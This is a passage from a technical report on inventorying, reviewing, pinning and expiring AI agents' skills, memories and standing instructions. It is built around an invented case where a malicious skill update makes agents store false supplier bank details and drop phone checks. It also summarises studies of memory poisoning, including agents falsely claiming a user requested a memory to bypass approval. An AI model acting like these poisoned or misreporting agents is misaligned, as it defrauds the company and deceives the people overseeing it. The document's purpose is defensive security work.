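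"Last use" needs a definition for each kind of item. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a record for each run of the agent that separates the skills installed from those the software showed to the model, those the model selected and those it activated. Most of these stages are weak evidence that anyone needs a skill. In Claude Code, for example, every installed skill would count as shown in every session. The date of last activation is more useful for a skill, and the date of last retrieval for a memory. A standing instruction loads every time, so its last-use date doesn't help decide whether to keep it.

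People are most likely to leave out the reason for an approval. Li points out that ordinary version control records who changed a file and when, but not the evidence that justified accepting the change. An inventory should also record refusals. In the Cincinnati case, the decision against the tool existed only as a message between agents, and Cuadros and Maiga conclude that software should enforce such decisions. An entry for the refused tool would at least give an installer something to check.

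### Capturing provenance

The parent-items field is the hardest to fill in afterwards, so the agent's software should collect the information when it saves an item. Two small logs are enough. The first has an entry for each memory or instruction the agent writes, with the time, the session and the immediate source, such as a user's message or a web page. The second lists the items that entered the model's context in each session, with their content hashes and load times. A memory's record then needs only a session identifier and a time for anyone to look up what the agent had read by that point. Someone must still decide which of those items count as parents.

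In Claude Code, a hook at the start of each session could save a list of the installed items and their hashes. The transcript could show which skills loaded later, but someone would have to extract that information before Claude Code deletes the transcript. OpenClaw's transcripts also record the agent's tool calls and the state of its context, and *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* rates them the most informative files in the system.

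An organisation that starts an inventory today will find many older memories whose origin nobody can reconstruct. It should enter "unknown" in their parent-items field, because a blank could mean either that the memory has no parents or that nobody has looked.

### The invoice skill's record

In the invented invoice case, a record for agent 17 of the 200 might look like this on day 9, just before the company revokes the skill.

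| Field | Invoice skill | Memory 1 | Standing instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | S-31 | A17-M1 | A17-I1 |
| Kind | Skill | Memory | Standing instruction |
| Source | Public registry, automatic update | Agent 17, invoice session on day 1 | Agent 17, invoice session on day 3 |
| Version and content hash | Day 0 update, hash 9c41 (replaced 27be) | First version, hash e802 | First version, hash 51fa |
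| Approver and reason | Nobody. The head of accounts approved version 27be, to save typing | Nobody | Nobody |
| Owner | Head of accounts | The employee who uses agent 17 | The employee who uses agent 17 |
| Scope | All 200 agents | Agent 17, when it retrieves the memory | Agent 17, every session |
| Permissions | Any file, program or network access the agent has | None of its own, but can affect payments | None of its own, but can affect payments |
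| Last use | Day 9 | Day 8 | Day 9, as in every session |
| Parent items | None | S-31 (9c41) | S-31 (9c41) and A17-M1 |
| Review date | Overdue since day 0 | Overdue since day 1 | Overdue since day 3 |
| Expiry date | Not set | Not set | Not set |

Memory 1 records that a supplier has moved to a new bank. The other five differ from it in their identifiers, hashes, dates and text. Memories 2 and 3 give new bank details for two more suppliers. Memory 4 records that staff no longer phone suppliers to confirm such changes, and memory 5 records that the last payment to a new account went through without trouble. Memory 6 records that one supplier sends its invoices as scanned images. Memory 6 may well be true and useful, but it has the same parent as the others, so somebody should check it.

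The skill's approval entry would have been a warning on day 0, because the approved hash no longer matched the installed one. On day 9, a search for items with parent S-31 (9c41) finds all the skill's descendants across the company. Without the parent field, staff would have to search every memory and instruction for suspicious words. A search for "bank" would probably miss memory 4, which removes a safeguard against this fraud.

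All 200 copies of the skill have the same hash, so they can share one record with a list of locations. The memories need separate records, even when their wording is similar, because each agent wrote its own.

### Skill records and bills of materials

Li's survey offers a seven-field record for comparing research systems whose skills change over time. The fields cover when a skill applies, what it does, when it stops, how to call it, how to edit it, how to verify it, and which version it replaced. They suit someone improving a collection of skills, but they don't include an owner, permissions or an expiry date. The last field, lineage, is also narrower than parent items. It would show that the malicious update replaced the clean invoice skill, but not that the update led to memory 4, because memory 4 replaced nothing. The verification field is worth borrowing for important skills, because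 a test that staff can run again is more useful than a note that someone once tested the skill.

Software companies already keep a different kind of inventory, the *software bill of materials* (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces the idea to the parts lists that manufacturers use. The two most common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. The current international baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote with partners from other countries. An SBOM that meets it records each component's producer, name, version, identifiers, licence, hash and dependencies.

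A software bill of materials (SBOM) suits a plugin's code but not most other items. CISA wants readers to be able to conclude that a reported flaw in a component doesn't affect them if the component isn't listed. But it lets SBOM authors leave out files that aren't code. A company could follow the guidance and still omit the invoice skill's SKILL.md and all its memories and instructions, so a reader couldn't conclude from their absence that the agent doesn't have them.

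Two of CISA's practices carry over to an agent's inventory. Authors should say whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. CISA also suggests recording code pasted from another project as a modified copy of the original. The same approach would work for a skill whose text someone has pasted into a CLAUDE.md file, where a search for skill folders would not find it.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI version of the software bill of materials (SBOM), in seven groups: metadata, system properties, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. None of the groups is for skills, memories or standing instructions. A developer could list them under "system components", but the examples there are models, databases and other software tools. The guidance is voluntary and open to revision.

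Several research proposals come closer to a complete inventory. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) defines an inventory of skills in CycloneDX, a format that existing security software can read. It includes hashes, declared permissions, dependencies, provenance and known vulnerabilities, but doesn't cover memories. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an inventory that would include system prompts and an agent's initial memories, but it has no working tool. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) focuses on what an agent has permission to do, information that component lists leave out.

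*AgentFlow* (2026) automatically generates an inventory from agents' source code, including which tools each agent can call and how information passes through memory. Source code can show whether an agent is able to write memories, but not which memories it has written. For now, an organisation can use a software bill of materials (SBOM) for the code inside its plugins and link it by identifier to its own records of everything else.

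### What an inventory misses

Even a thorough search will miss anything the customer can't see. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a study of commercial agents, distinguishes memories that users can view from internal ones that the product may hide from them. Some agents also draw on old conversations without saving a separate memory. The customer can record that a hidden store exists and ask the supplier about it, but can't list its contents.

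Agents also keep state in ordinary project files that people don't usually think of as memory. *Memorix* gives patches, intermediate results and saved tool output as examples, which agents often read again in later sessions. Listing every project file would make the inventory useless, so a practical compromise is to list the files that the agent created or changed and later read again.

An agent's influence can also extend beyond its own storage. *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists messages, payments, database entries and support tickets among the things an agent starts but no longer fully controls. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that once an agent's output reaches shared records, editing the agent's memory no longer covers everything affected. In the invoice case, an agent might have copied the false bank details into the company's supplier file. Other staff and programs would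 then rely on those details, and an inventory of agent items would not include the file.

An inventory can also miss information held in open sessions. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) describes how an agent turns what it reads into summaries, plans and cached data, which can survive after someone deletes the original memory. A search of the disk won't find all of these, so the inventory should at least list which sessions were open and when they began.

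### The objection that provenance costs too much

Automatic logs are a more practical way to record the origin of every item than filling in records by hand. If each record took up a kilobyte, records for all 315,400 of the example company's items would fit in about 315 megabytes. About 95% of those items, or 300,000, are memories, and someone who spent two minutes on each memory would need 10,000 hours. That much manual work is hard to justify because most memories are harmless.

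There is little direct evidence on how much computing an inventory takes. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) reports only a modest overhead for tracking the components that software uses as it runs. However, its tests used data-analysis programs, and the overhead may be different for an agent that writes memories all day.

An easier alternative is to save a complete copy of the agent's memory every day and restore an earlier one if something goes wrong. Lin and colleagues note that this doesn't require knowing where each memory came from. However, restoring an old copy also deletes any legitimate memories added since it was made. Daily copies may be enough for an agent that summarises news. For agents that handle payments, the company would probably want to remove seven items from each and keep the rest.

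Complete provenance is also impossible in a stricter sense, because a log can show that the invoice skill was in the model's context when the agent wrote memory 6, but not whether the skill influenced that memory. The list of possible sources will therefore include some that had no influence, and staff will sometimes review memories that were fine. This is still far less work than reviewing every memory.

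The logs also create a privacy risk if they contain the full text of each memory, because they preserve personal details after someone has deleted the memory. Identifiers, times and hashes are enough for most fields, and the organisation can keep the underlying transcripts for a shorter period.

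## Reviewing items before and after they are admitted

Somebody has to decide which items in an agent's inventory should keep influencing it. In the invoice case, a more careful review at installation would not have helped, because the skill was harmless then and nobody reviewed what came later. Items need a review before they first reach the model, whenever something relevant changes, and occasionally in case a change went unnoticed.

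### What to check for each kind of item

Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, includes a checklist for reviewing skills. The reviewer reads every file in the skill's folder, runs the scripts in a sandbox and compares what they do with the skill's stated purpose. They also look for web addresses, stored passwords, instructions to hide actions from the user, and combinations of abilities, such as reading files and accessing the network, that could together be used to send data out of the company. Authors should not review their own skills.

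A skill can pass all these checks and still make the agent worse, for example because its description is so broad that the model picks it over a more suitable skill. Anthropic wants authors to submit three to five test requests with each skill, including some that should not trigger it. The reviewer runs the requests with only that skill enabled, then with the other installed skills enabled too, on every model the organisation uses. So few requests will catch only obvious faults, but later reviewers can rerun them.

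Plugins are difficult to review because one approval covers many parts. The software company Red Hat (2026) describes how a skill can invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an outside service, even though the user agreed only to an installation. The reviewer has to list the parts and follow each chain of calls to its end.

Anthropic's checklist doesn't cover memories or standing instructions. The last two rows of the table follow from how those items work.

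| Kind | What to read | What to test or confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Every file in the folder, and any web page the instructions rely on | Whether it activates for the right requests, and whether other skills still work |
| Plugin | Every component, starting with those that run without the model choosing them | Which services it contacts and which credentials it uses |
| Memory | The text, and the material from which the agent wrote it | Whether it is true, and whether it records a fact or tells the agent what to do |
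| Standing instruction | The text, the files it imports and the other instructions that load with it | Whether anyone still wants it, whether it conflicts with another, and whether it should be a hook |

The reviewer should use the session log, not the agent's own account, to find out where a memory came from. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on agents that had to ask for approval before risky actions. One attack succeeded under every design because the agent claimed that a user had asked for a memory, and the policy let such memories through without an approval prompt.

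Agents also write poor items when nobody is attacking them. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, let agents learn skills from their own work, then added the kinds of noise found in real offices: irrelevant remarks in the request, outdated files, gaps in the logs, or results attached to the wrong attempt. The skills still helped on average, but the agents kept only 25.5% to 42.1% of the improvement they gained from clean records, depending on the type of noise.

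### Admission gates for skills that agents write

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when nobody reviews such skills. An agent attempted 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of hard command-line tasks that a program marks. It wrote short skills from the records of its attempts, then tried the same 50 tasks again with those skills in its context. It did this for five rounds. In the ungated condition, every new skill went straight into the pool that the model reads. In the gated condition, each skill had to pass two gates before the agent could read it.

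The first gate tests whether a skill is harmless by itself, and the skill must pass three checks. First, a program checks its format. The agent then attempts 14 other tasks with and without the skill, and the skill fails if it lowers the success rate. Finally, a language model checks the skill for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe advice.

The second gate screens for skills that do harm only when combined with others. The software starts with an empty set and adds whichever candidate most improves the agent's success on the 14 tasks, averaged over three attempts at each. It repeats this until no remaining candidate improves the average, so a skill that makes no difference can pass the first gate but not the second.

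| Round | Ungated: skills in pool | Ungated: success | Gated: skills in pool | Gated: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

The same agent solved 46% with three handwritten skills and no learning. By the fifth round, the ungated agent had lost most of its gains, while the gated agent was still improving with about a fifth as many skills.

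Shang and colleagues then ran the gated version again, removing one part at a time. Final success fell from 72% to 62% without the trial on other tasks, 64% without the second gate, 68% without the language model's reading and 70% without the format check. The trial probably matters most because it is the only check in the first gate that measures what the agent does with a skill. Without the second gate, the pool grew to 58 skills, and the agent did worse even though each skill had passed on its own. The format check may contribute nothing, since removing it lowered success by only two points, or one task in 50.

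Shang and colleagues also tried cleaning up the ungated pool afterwards. By the fifth round, success had dropped 12.3 points from its peak. Removing the eight skills identified as the sources of harm recovered 1.7 points. Removing those eight and all their descendants recovered 6.7 points in total, but that required a record of descent that real systems rarely keep. They conclude that contamination is irreversible and that review must come before admission, but this is too strong because they tested only deletions. Restoring a saved copy of the round 3 pool would bring back its 105 skills and the 62% success rate, but lose the 74 skills added later.

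The main results are also less certain than the curves suggest. The 95% confidence intervals are about 30 points wide, and those of the two conditions overlap. Shang and colleagues base their argument on the shapes of the curves, which they say could not arise by chance over 50 tasks. A rough calculation, treating each task as one observation and the results as independent, supports only part of this. A gap as large as the final one (72% against 50%) would arise by chance about one time in 50, and a drop as large as the ungated agent's (from 62% to 50%) about one time in five. The advantage of the gates is therefore better supported than the claim that an ungated pool eventually makes an agent worse.

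All these scores come from the tasks on which the agent learned its skills, and Shang and colleagues call them an optimistic upper bound. On 25 tasks they had set aside, the gated pool raised success from 32% to 44%, a gain of three tasks, but they report no result for the ungated pool. They compared both pools on outside tasks only once, using 200 requests to turn a sentence into a single command. The gated pool scored 69.0%, the ungated pool of 179 skills 65.5%, and the three handwritten skills 57.5%. The ungated pool therefore produced 16 more correct answers than the handwritten skills, and the gates added another seven.

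*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly modest benefit from a different check. Its system lets an agent change its skills only after a successful task, and only if the success came from something reusable that the agent had discovered. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the system improved three models' scores by 0.9 to 2.6 points. A simpler method that turned completed tasks into skills without this check matched it on one model and made the other two perform worse than they did with no skills.

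An organisation could copy the basic arrangement without the experiments by storing what an agent writes but keeping it out of later sessions until it passes a check. The trial on other tasks is harder to copy. It needs tasks with known answers, and although Shang and colleagues say it requires no model calls, that seems to leave out the calls the agent makes during the trial. With 14 tasks and three attempts at each, one lucky success adds 2.4 percentage points, enough to get a useless skill through the second gate. The trial also would not reliably stop an attacker, since the malicious invoice skill would pass if none of the test invoices involved a change of bank.

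### Pinning and the timing of updates

To pin a skill by its content, the reviewer computes a hash of every file at the end of the review and records it in the inventory. The deployment software recomputes the hash and does not load the skill if the two differ. Repeating the comparison at the start of each session would also catch edits made after deployment.

Unless an approved item is pinned to a specific version, it can change within minutes of approval. Anthropic warns that if an API request doesn't name a skill's version, it uses the latest one, so an upload by anyone in the workspace immediately changes what production agents run. Red Hat describes the same problem with plugins, where reinstalling one fetches whatever is on the developer's main branch at that moment.

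A pin works only if the agent enforces it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* (September 2026) reported that four coding agents did not check whether the plugin they installed was the version named in the pin. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0 (Constantin, *Plugin4Shell*, 2026). By 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for GitHub Copilot, and Google will not fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no mention of the fix in Claude Code's release notes, so administrators should check the version number. A separate hash check of the installed files is worthwhile with any of the four agents.

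Once an item is pinned, the organisation has to decide when to move it to a new version. It can install updates automatically, hold them until a reviewer approves them, or install them after a waiting period. The table applies these policies to the malicious update of the invoice skill and to an urgent fix released on the same day. It assumes that somebody would still have discovered the malicious update on day 9 and warned the company at once.

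| Policy | Malicious update of day 0 | Urgent fix of day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Arrives on day 0 and runs for nine days | Arrives on day 0 |
| Seven-day wait | Arrives on day 7 and runs for two days | Arrives on day 7 |
| Fourteen-day wait | Never arrives | Arrives on day 14 |
| Held for review | Arrives only if a reviewer misses the problem | Arrives when a reviewer gets to it |

Software developers increasingly wait before adopting new package releases. GitHub announced in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* that Dependabot, its tool for proposing package updates, has by default waited three days since July 2026. GitHub argues in *The case for a cooldown* that people usually catch malicious releases of popular packages within hours. A count by William Woodruff, reported in *package managers need to cool down* (2026), suggests a longer wait because the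 malicious version was available for less than a week in eight of ten attacks. Many projects had already chosen a longer wait. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that seven days was the most common general delay, chosen in 64.3% of cases. They did not study whether the delay protected the projects that chose it.

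There are two objections to reading much into Woodruff's count. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) points out that past attacks happened when few people waited, and that nobody knows how long detection would take if everyone did. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that those who wait rely on others to install the update first and be harmed if it is malicious, and proposes that registries hold every release in a public queue instead. Both arguments are somewhat weaker if scanners and researchers find the malware without installing it for real work, as they often do with packages.

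A waiting period is less reliable for skills. The malicious Paperclip skills went unreported for three weeks, so even a fourteen-day wait would have let them through. Waiting still takes little effort and protects against attacks that someone notices quickly, but for skills it can't replace reading the changes.

Holding updates back can also leave known security flaws unfixed for longer. Dependabot mostly avoids this by exempting security updates. That exception is harder to make for a skill, because often the only evidence that an update is an urgent fix is the publisher's word, which a malicious publisher would also give. Holding updates is worse if nobody then reviews them. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long projects in Maven, the main registry for Java packages, took to adopt security fixes. The median was 110.6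 days for projects with no sign of Dependabot and 10.4 days for those that had configured it to propose all new versions. Well-run projects are more likely to configure Dependabot, so it may account for only part of the difference.

Holding updates is probably right for skills and plugins that can affect payments, credentials or deletions, provided a named person has a few days to review each update. For the rest, a wait of one or two weeks is a reasonable default. Keeping the previous version makes it possible to undo a bad update.

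### Events that reopen an approval

An approval rests on the facts at the time, and six kinds of event can change them.

| Event | How to notice it | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Changed content | The hash no longer matches, or a web page the item relies on has changed | The differences, then the test requests |
| New owner | The publisher's account or the repository's address changes | The whole item, with updates on hold |
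| New permission | The item asks for another tool or credential, or the agent gains one | What the item could now cause |
| New model | The agent's supplier or administrator switches models | The test requests |
| Long disuse | The last-use date is, say, 90 days old | Whether anyone still needs it |
| Incident | A warning names the item, its publisher or a parent item | Everything from the same source, with the item switched off meanwhile |

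Skills change often, and a person may not have considered the changes. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructed the history of 3,159 skills and found that more than a third of the recorded revisions carried the signature of an AI agent or another automated program. Version numbers don't help much in identifying which changes matter. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined ClawHub skills with more than 20 versions and found that some releases had changed nothing of substance. So a reviewer needs to see the differences between the approved text and the new one.

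*SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a copy of a skill before each change, lists the differences and reviews them before release. By default, software agents carry out the review, and the test of the full process followed only one skill. A person should still make the decision on high-risk items.

A change of owner warrants a full review even if the files are identical, because the next update will come from someone who hasn't been assessed. The 925 hijacked or hijackable skills AIR counted were exposed this way, through their repositories.

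New permissions are easy to miss when the agent gains them rather than the item. Suppose the company approved the invoice skill while its agents could only read invoices, and a year later let them make payments. The skill's hash, owner and header would be unchanged, but an error in it could now cost money. Whoever grants an agent a new permission should check which items can use it.

A useful skill can become a hindrance when the model changes. Liu and colleagues gave three models the same fixed library of 10,000 curated skills. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, success rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.2 and 4.0 for GPT-5.4 mini, but fell by 1.7 for the much stronger GPT-5.5. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 lost 10 points. Shang and colleagues found that their 37 gated skills helped all five models they tried, though each gained only two to four tasks out of 25. A stronger model may need less help and have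 more to lose from outdated advice, so it is worth rerunning the test requests after a model change.

### Periodic review, duplicates and conflicts

Some items go wrong without any event that would prompt a review. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) describes skills that become outdated when the software they explain changes. The skill's files stay the same, and the agent may follow the old advice without producing an error. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) reports that 53% of adopted skills received no updates after people added them to a project, so many copies are at risk.

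Periodic review is meant for these items. Anthropic recommends rerunning the tests periodically but doesn't specify how often. A sensible start would be every three months for items that can affect money, credentials or deletions, and once a year for other skills and plugins. If several reviews in a row find nothing, the interval can be longer. An expiry date covers the case where nobody does the review.

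A periodic review is also the best time to look for duplicates and conflicts, since a reviewer who sees one item at a time won't notice them. Duplicates take up space in the model's context and make it harder for the model to choose the right skill. Anthropic advises against adding more skills once tests show that the model has started to miss the right one. Duplicates also complicate revocation, since every copy must be removed.

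To find conflicts, the reviewer can group items by the decision they affect and read each group together. In the invoice case, a group for "which bank account to pay" might contain the company's rule to use the supplier file and the agents' newer instruction to prefer the details on the invoice. Neither looks alarming alone, but they contradict each other. If two skills overlap without conflicting, someone can merge them and retire the originals. The merged skill is a new item, so it needs its own review and test requests.

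### Approval fatigue

Each of these reviews depends on the reviewer paying attention, and people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss a permission prompt, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

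Professional reviewers can also start approving out of habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Among those whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% came to approve more and 35% less. The agents may have improved over the same period, but the reviewers' comments suggested that habit explained the shift better than justified trust did.

These studies concern permission prompts and code. Reviewing skills may be somewhat different, but the remedies are probably similar. *Habituation at the Gate* suggests rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals. The reviewer should see what an item could do and what has changed since the approved version, instead of just a file name and a button. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline. Software therefore shouldn't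 start approving a kind of item automatically just because someone has accepted it many times.

Reducing the number of approval requests helps only if the important ones remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated a policy that asked for approval only when a payment was large or went to someone new. Attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and 25 of those percentage points came from actions the policy allowed without asking. The exact numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly people tire.

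Scanners can do some of the routine reviewing. Anthropic offers organisations a scanner that passes a skill, attaches a warning or blocks it. It doesn't check skills added before the organisation turned it on or skills uploaded through the API, so a person still needs to review those.

### Choosing what to review first

Anthropic's guide rates a skill as a high concern if it contains scripts, web addresses, stored passwords, connections to outside services or instructions to get around safety rules. Broad access to files is a medium concern. These ratings work for skills, but they would rank memory 4 in the invoice case (the note that staff no longer phone suppliers) near the bottom. To rank all four kinds of item together, the reviewer should consider the worst action each item could lead to, how many agents and sessions it reaches, and whether anyone has approved its current text.

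| Priority | Items | Invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything a warning or incident names, with its descendants | The skill and everything it led to, from day 9 |
| 2 | Unapproved text that can affect payments, credentials or deletions | The skill from day 0, then memory 4 and the standing instruction |
| 3 | Other items that load in every session or on many agents | Plugins that all 200 agents share |
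| 4 | Items with no owner or no recent use | Skills left behind by former staff |
| 5 | Everything else | Most of the 300,000 memories |

Shared items come first within each row because one review covers many copies. If all 200 agents have the same 40 skills and 12 plugins, 52 reviews cover 10,400 installed copies.

Memories are mostly unique, so the reviewer has to sample them, and where the sample comes from matters far more than its size. On day 9, about 1,000 of the company's 300,000 memories are misleading, and a random sample of 100 has only a 28% chance of including at least one. If each agent has 20 memories written since day 0 in sessions that dealt with payments, there are 4,000 of these in total, and a quarter of them are misleading. A random sample of ten from this group has a 94% chance of including at least one misleading memory, and takes about 20 minutes to read. The reviewer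 must still recognise that memory as false, which means phoning the supplier if the memory gives a changed bank account.

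## Setting expiry dates

If nobody reviews an item in time, an expiry date withdraws its permission automatically, unless a person or a program has renewed it.

Expiry dates work only if the software that loads items compares each date with today's and leaves out whatever has lapsed. A line in a skill such as "valid until March" is much weaker, because the model may read it and use the skill anyway. The software doesn't have to delete expired items. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) describes a form of soft revocation in which replaced facts stay in storage, each with a pointer to its replacement. If expired items stay in storage too, someone can quickly restore one that lapsed by mistake, so the company can set shorter dates with less risk.

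### Why web certificates now expire sooner

A web certificate is a signed file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site and not an impostor. The organisation that issues it, called a certificate authority, revokes it if, for example, someone steals the site's private key. Browsers used to ask the authority during a connection whether the certificate was still good. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by a developer of Google's Chrome browser, explains why this gave little protection. A browser often can't reach the authority, for instance on a public network that blocks other traffic until the user signs in. Refusing every such connection would have broken ordinary browsing, so browsers connected anyway when they got no answer, a policy called *soft-fail*. But an attacker who can intercept the connection can generally block the check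 too.

Chrome's developers planned to drop online revocation checks and send browsers a list of revoked certificates through the update system. An attacker would then have to block updates continuously from the day of the revocation. The industry also responded by shortening certificates' lifetimes. A browser can enforce an expiry date using only the certificate and its own clock, so an attacker has no outside check to block.

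*Ballot SC081v3* (2025) of the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree common rules, cuts the maximum lifetime of a public certificate in stages from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five authorities voted for the change, five abstained, and all four browser makers that voted supported it. The ballot calls revocation services unreliable, partly because several parties have to act before a revocation takes effect, but calls the enforcement of lifetimes "incredibly reliable". It also argues that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue and becomes less trustworthy as time passes. An agent's memories likewise record what was true when they were saved and become less trustworthy with age.

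The limit on certificate lifetimes has been 200 days since 15 March 2026. It falls to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 on 15 March 2029. Some authorities are moving early. DigiCert will reduce its maximum to 99 days on 1 March 2027. Let's Encrypt will cut its default from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027, according to its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026), and to 45 in February 2028, according to its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

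Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last just over six days. These are optional for domain names but compulsory for IP addresses, because IP addresses are more transient (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). An agent's more transient items also need shorter lifetimes, since a note about this week's staffing goes out of date much sooner than one about the company's legal name.

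When a website's certificate expires, visitors see a warning and complain, but an expired skill can go unnoticed. The software should therefore notify an item's owner before the expiry date and again when the item lapses.

### How much exposure a shorter lifetime saves

Suppose a skill turns malicious and the company revokes it *D* days later. Every installation is exposed for those *D* days. Most installations then check for revocations every *d* days. The revocation comes at a random point between two checks, so they run the skill for another *d*/2 days on average. A share *u* of installations never check, and they stop only when the skill's permission expires. If the lifetime is *T* days and the expiry dates are evenly spread, these installations have *T*/2 days left on average. Weighting the two groups by their shares gives:

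**Mean exposure per installation = D + (1 − u)d/2 + uT/2**

In the invoice case, *D* is 9. The table assumes that 160 of the 200 installations check daily and the other 40 never check, so *d* is 1 and *u* is 0.2.

| Lifetime | Until revocation | Until the next check | Until expiry | Mean exposure | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 9 days | 0.4 | 9.0 | 18.4 days | 99 days |
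| 14 days | 9 days | 0.4 | 1.4 | 10.8 days | 23 days |
| No expiry | 9 days | 0.4 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The whole reduction comes from the 40 installations that never check. They run the malicious skill for an average of 54 days with a 90-day lifetime and 16 days with a 14-day one, while the other 160 average 9.5 days either way. Shortening the lifetime from 14 days to 7 would lower the overall mean by only another 0.7 days and would double the number of renewals. With these figures, discovering the problem one day sooner lowers the mean as much as cutting ten days from the lifetime.

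The formula depends on three assumptions. The first is that expiry dates are evenly spread and installations renew only when they expire. Installations should renew earlier, in case something goes wrong, and Let's Encrypt recommends renewing about two-thirds of the way through the lifetime. An installation that always does this has at least a third of its lifetime left at any time, and two-thirds on average, which raises the means to 21.4 and 11.3 days.

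It also assumes that nobody can renew the skill after it is revoked, so renewals have to go through a service that checks whether the skill has been revoked. If each machine could extend its own dates, the 40 installations would run the skill indefinitely.

Finally, each installation has to enforce the expiry date itself. Software that relies on a server to check whether an item has expired, and keeps using the item when the server doesn't respond, has the soft-fail problem again. The drawback of local enforcement is that an installation that can't reach the renewal service will eventually lose legitimate skills. If skills last 14 days and are renewed two-thirds of the way through, an installation can keep them through an outage of between four and five days.

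The calculation covers only the skill. Its descendants have their own expiry dates, if they have any.

### Choosing a rule for each kind of item

A **fixed lifetime** ends on a date set in advance. It suits facts with a known end, such as a deadline or a temporary phone number. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026), a benchmark for memories stored in a model's parameters, treats this kind of expiry separately from correction, because a fact can stop being true without anyone saying so. The agent therefore has to record the expiry date when it saves the memory.

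Permission can also end with an **event**, such as the end of a project, a staff departure or a change of model. Li observes that skill libraries become outdated as tasks, tools, models and safety constraints change, none of which happens on a fixed schedule. The agent's software must be able to detect the event, perhaps through the staff directory. Many projects end without anyone formally closing them, so each item also needs a latest expiry date. When someone leaves, their own preferences should expire, but any company rules they maintained need a new owner. After a change of model, each skill only needs to be retested, because expiring every skill at once would leave the agents of little use on the day of the switch.

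With **renewal after review**, permission ends unless a person reviews the item and decides to keep it. This takes the most work, but it is the only rule under which anyone checks whether the item is still wanted. With **renewal by use**, each use restarts the expiry period.

These are reasonable starting points:

| Item | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill or plugin that can affect money, credentials or deletions | 14 days, renewed by a program, with a human review every three months | The invoice skill |
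| Other skill or plugin | 90 days, renewed by a program, with a yearly human review | A skill for formatting slides |
| Memory of a temporary fact | Fixed date | "The Leeds office is closed until 12 May" |
| Memory about a project or person | Event, with a latest date | A client's preferred report format |
| Memory of a lasting fact with serious consequences | Human review, with no automatic expiry | A user's allergy |
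| Preference in a standing instruction | The person's departure or a yearly review | "Write in British English" |
| Prohibition | Ends only when someone withdraws it | "Do not pay this supplier" |

The table leaves out renewal by use because use is a poor guide to whether an agent should keep something, even though renewing this way needs no work from anyone.

### What renewal by use keeps and loses

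In the invoice case, the agent retrieves the false memory about a supplier's new bank whenever that supplier sends an invoice. If the memory expires after 90 days without use and the supplier invoices monthly, it never expires. The malicious standing instruction loads in every session, so it doesn't expire either. Lin and colleagues warn that retention based on recent or frequent access can preserve an attacker's entries and discard legitimate ones. They also describe a study by Yang and colleagues of how later memory updates can renew an injected instruction and keep the agent's unauthorised behaviour going across sessions.

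A memory that the agent needs once a year expires too early under the same 90-day clock, lapsing 275 days before its next use.

An agent may never retrieve some of the memories it needs. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) found that the search system failed to retrieve 54% of the memories required by test questions in LongMemEval and 67% in LoCoMo, two benchmarks of long conversations. Software that judges memories by their effect on past answers can't distinguish these from useless ones, and deleting memories on that basis did no better than chance. Renewing memories only when they are used would drop them too, because the system never retrieves them. Behnam and Wang propose reserving a few places in the model's context for randomly chosen memories and measuring whether they help. This separated required memories from the rest somewhat better, but nothing they tried could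 predict from past questions how useful a memory would be for new ones.

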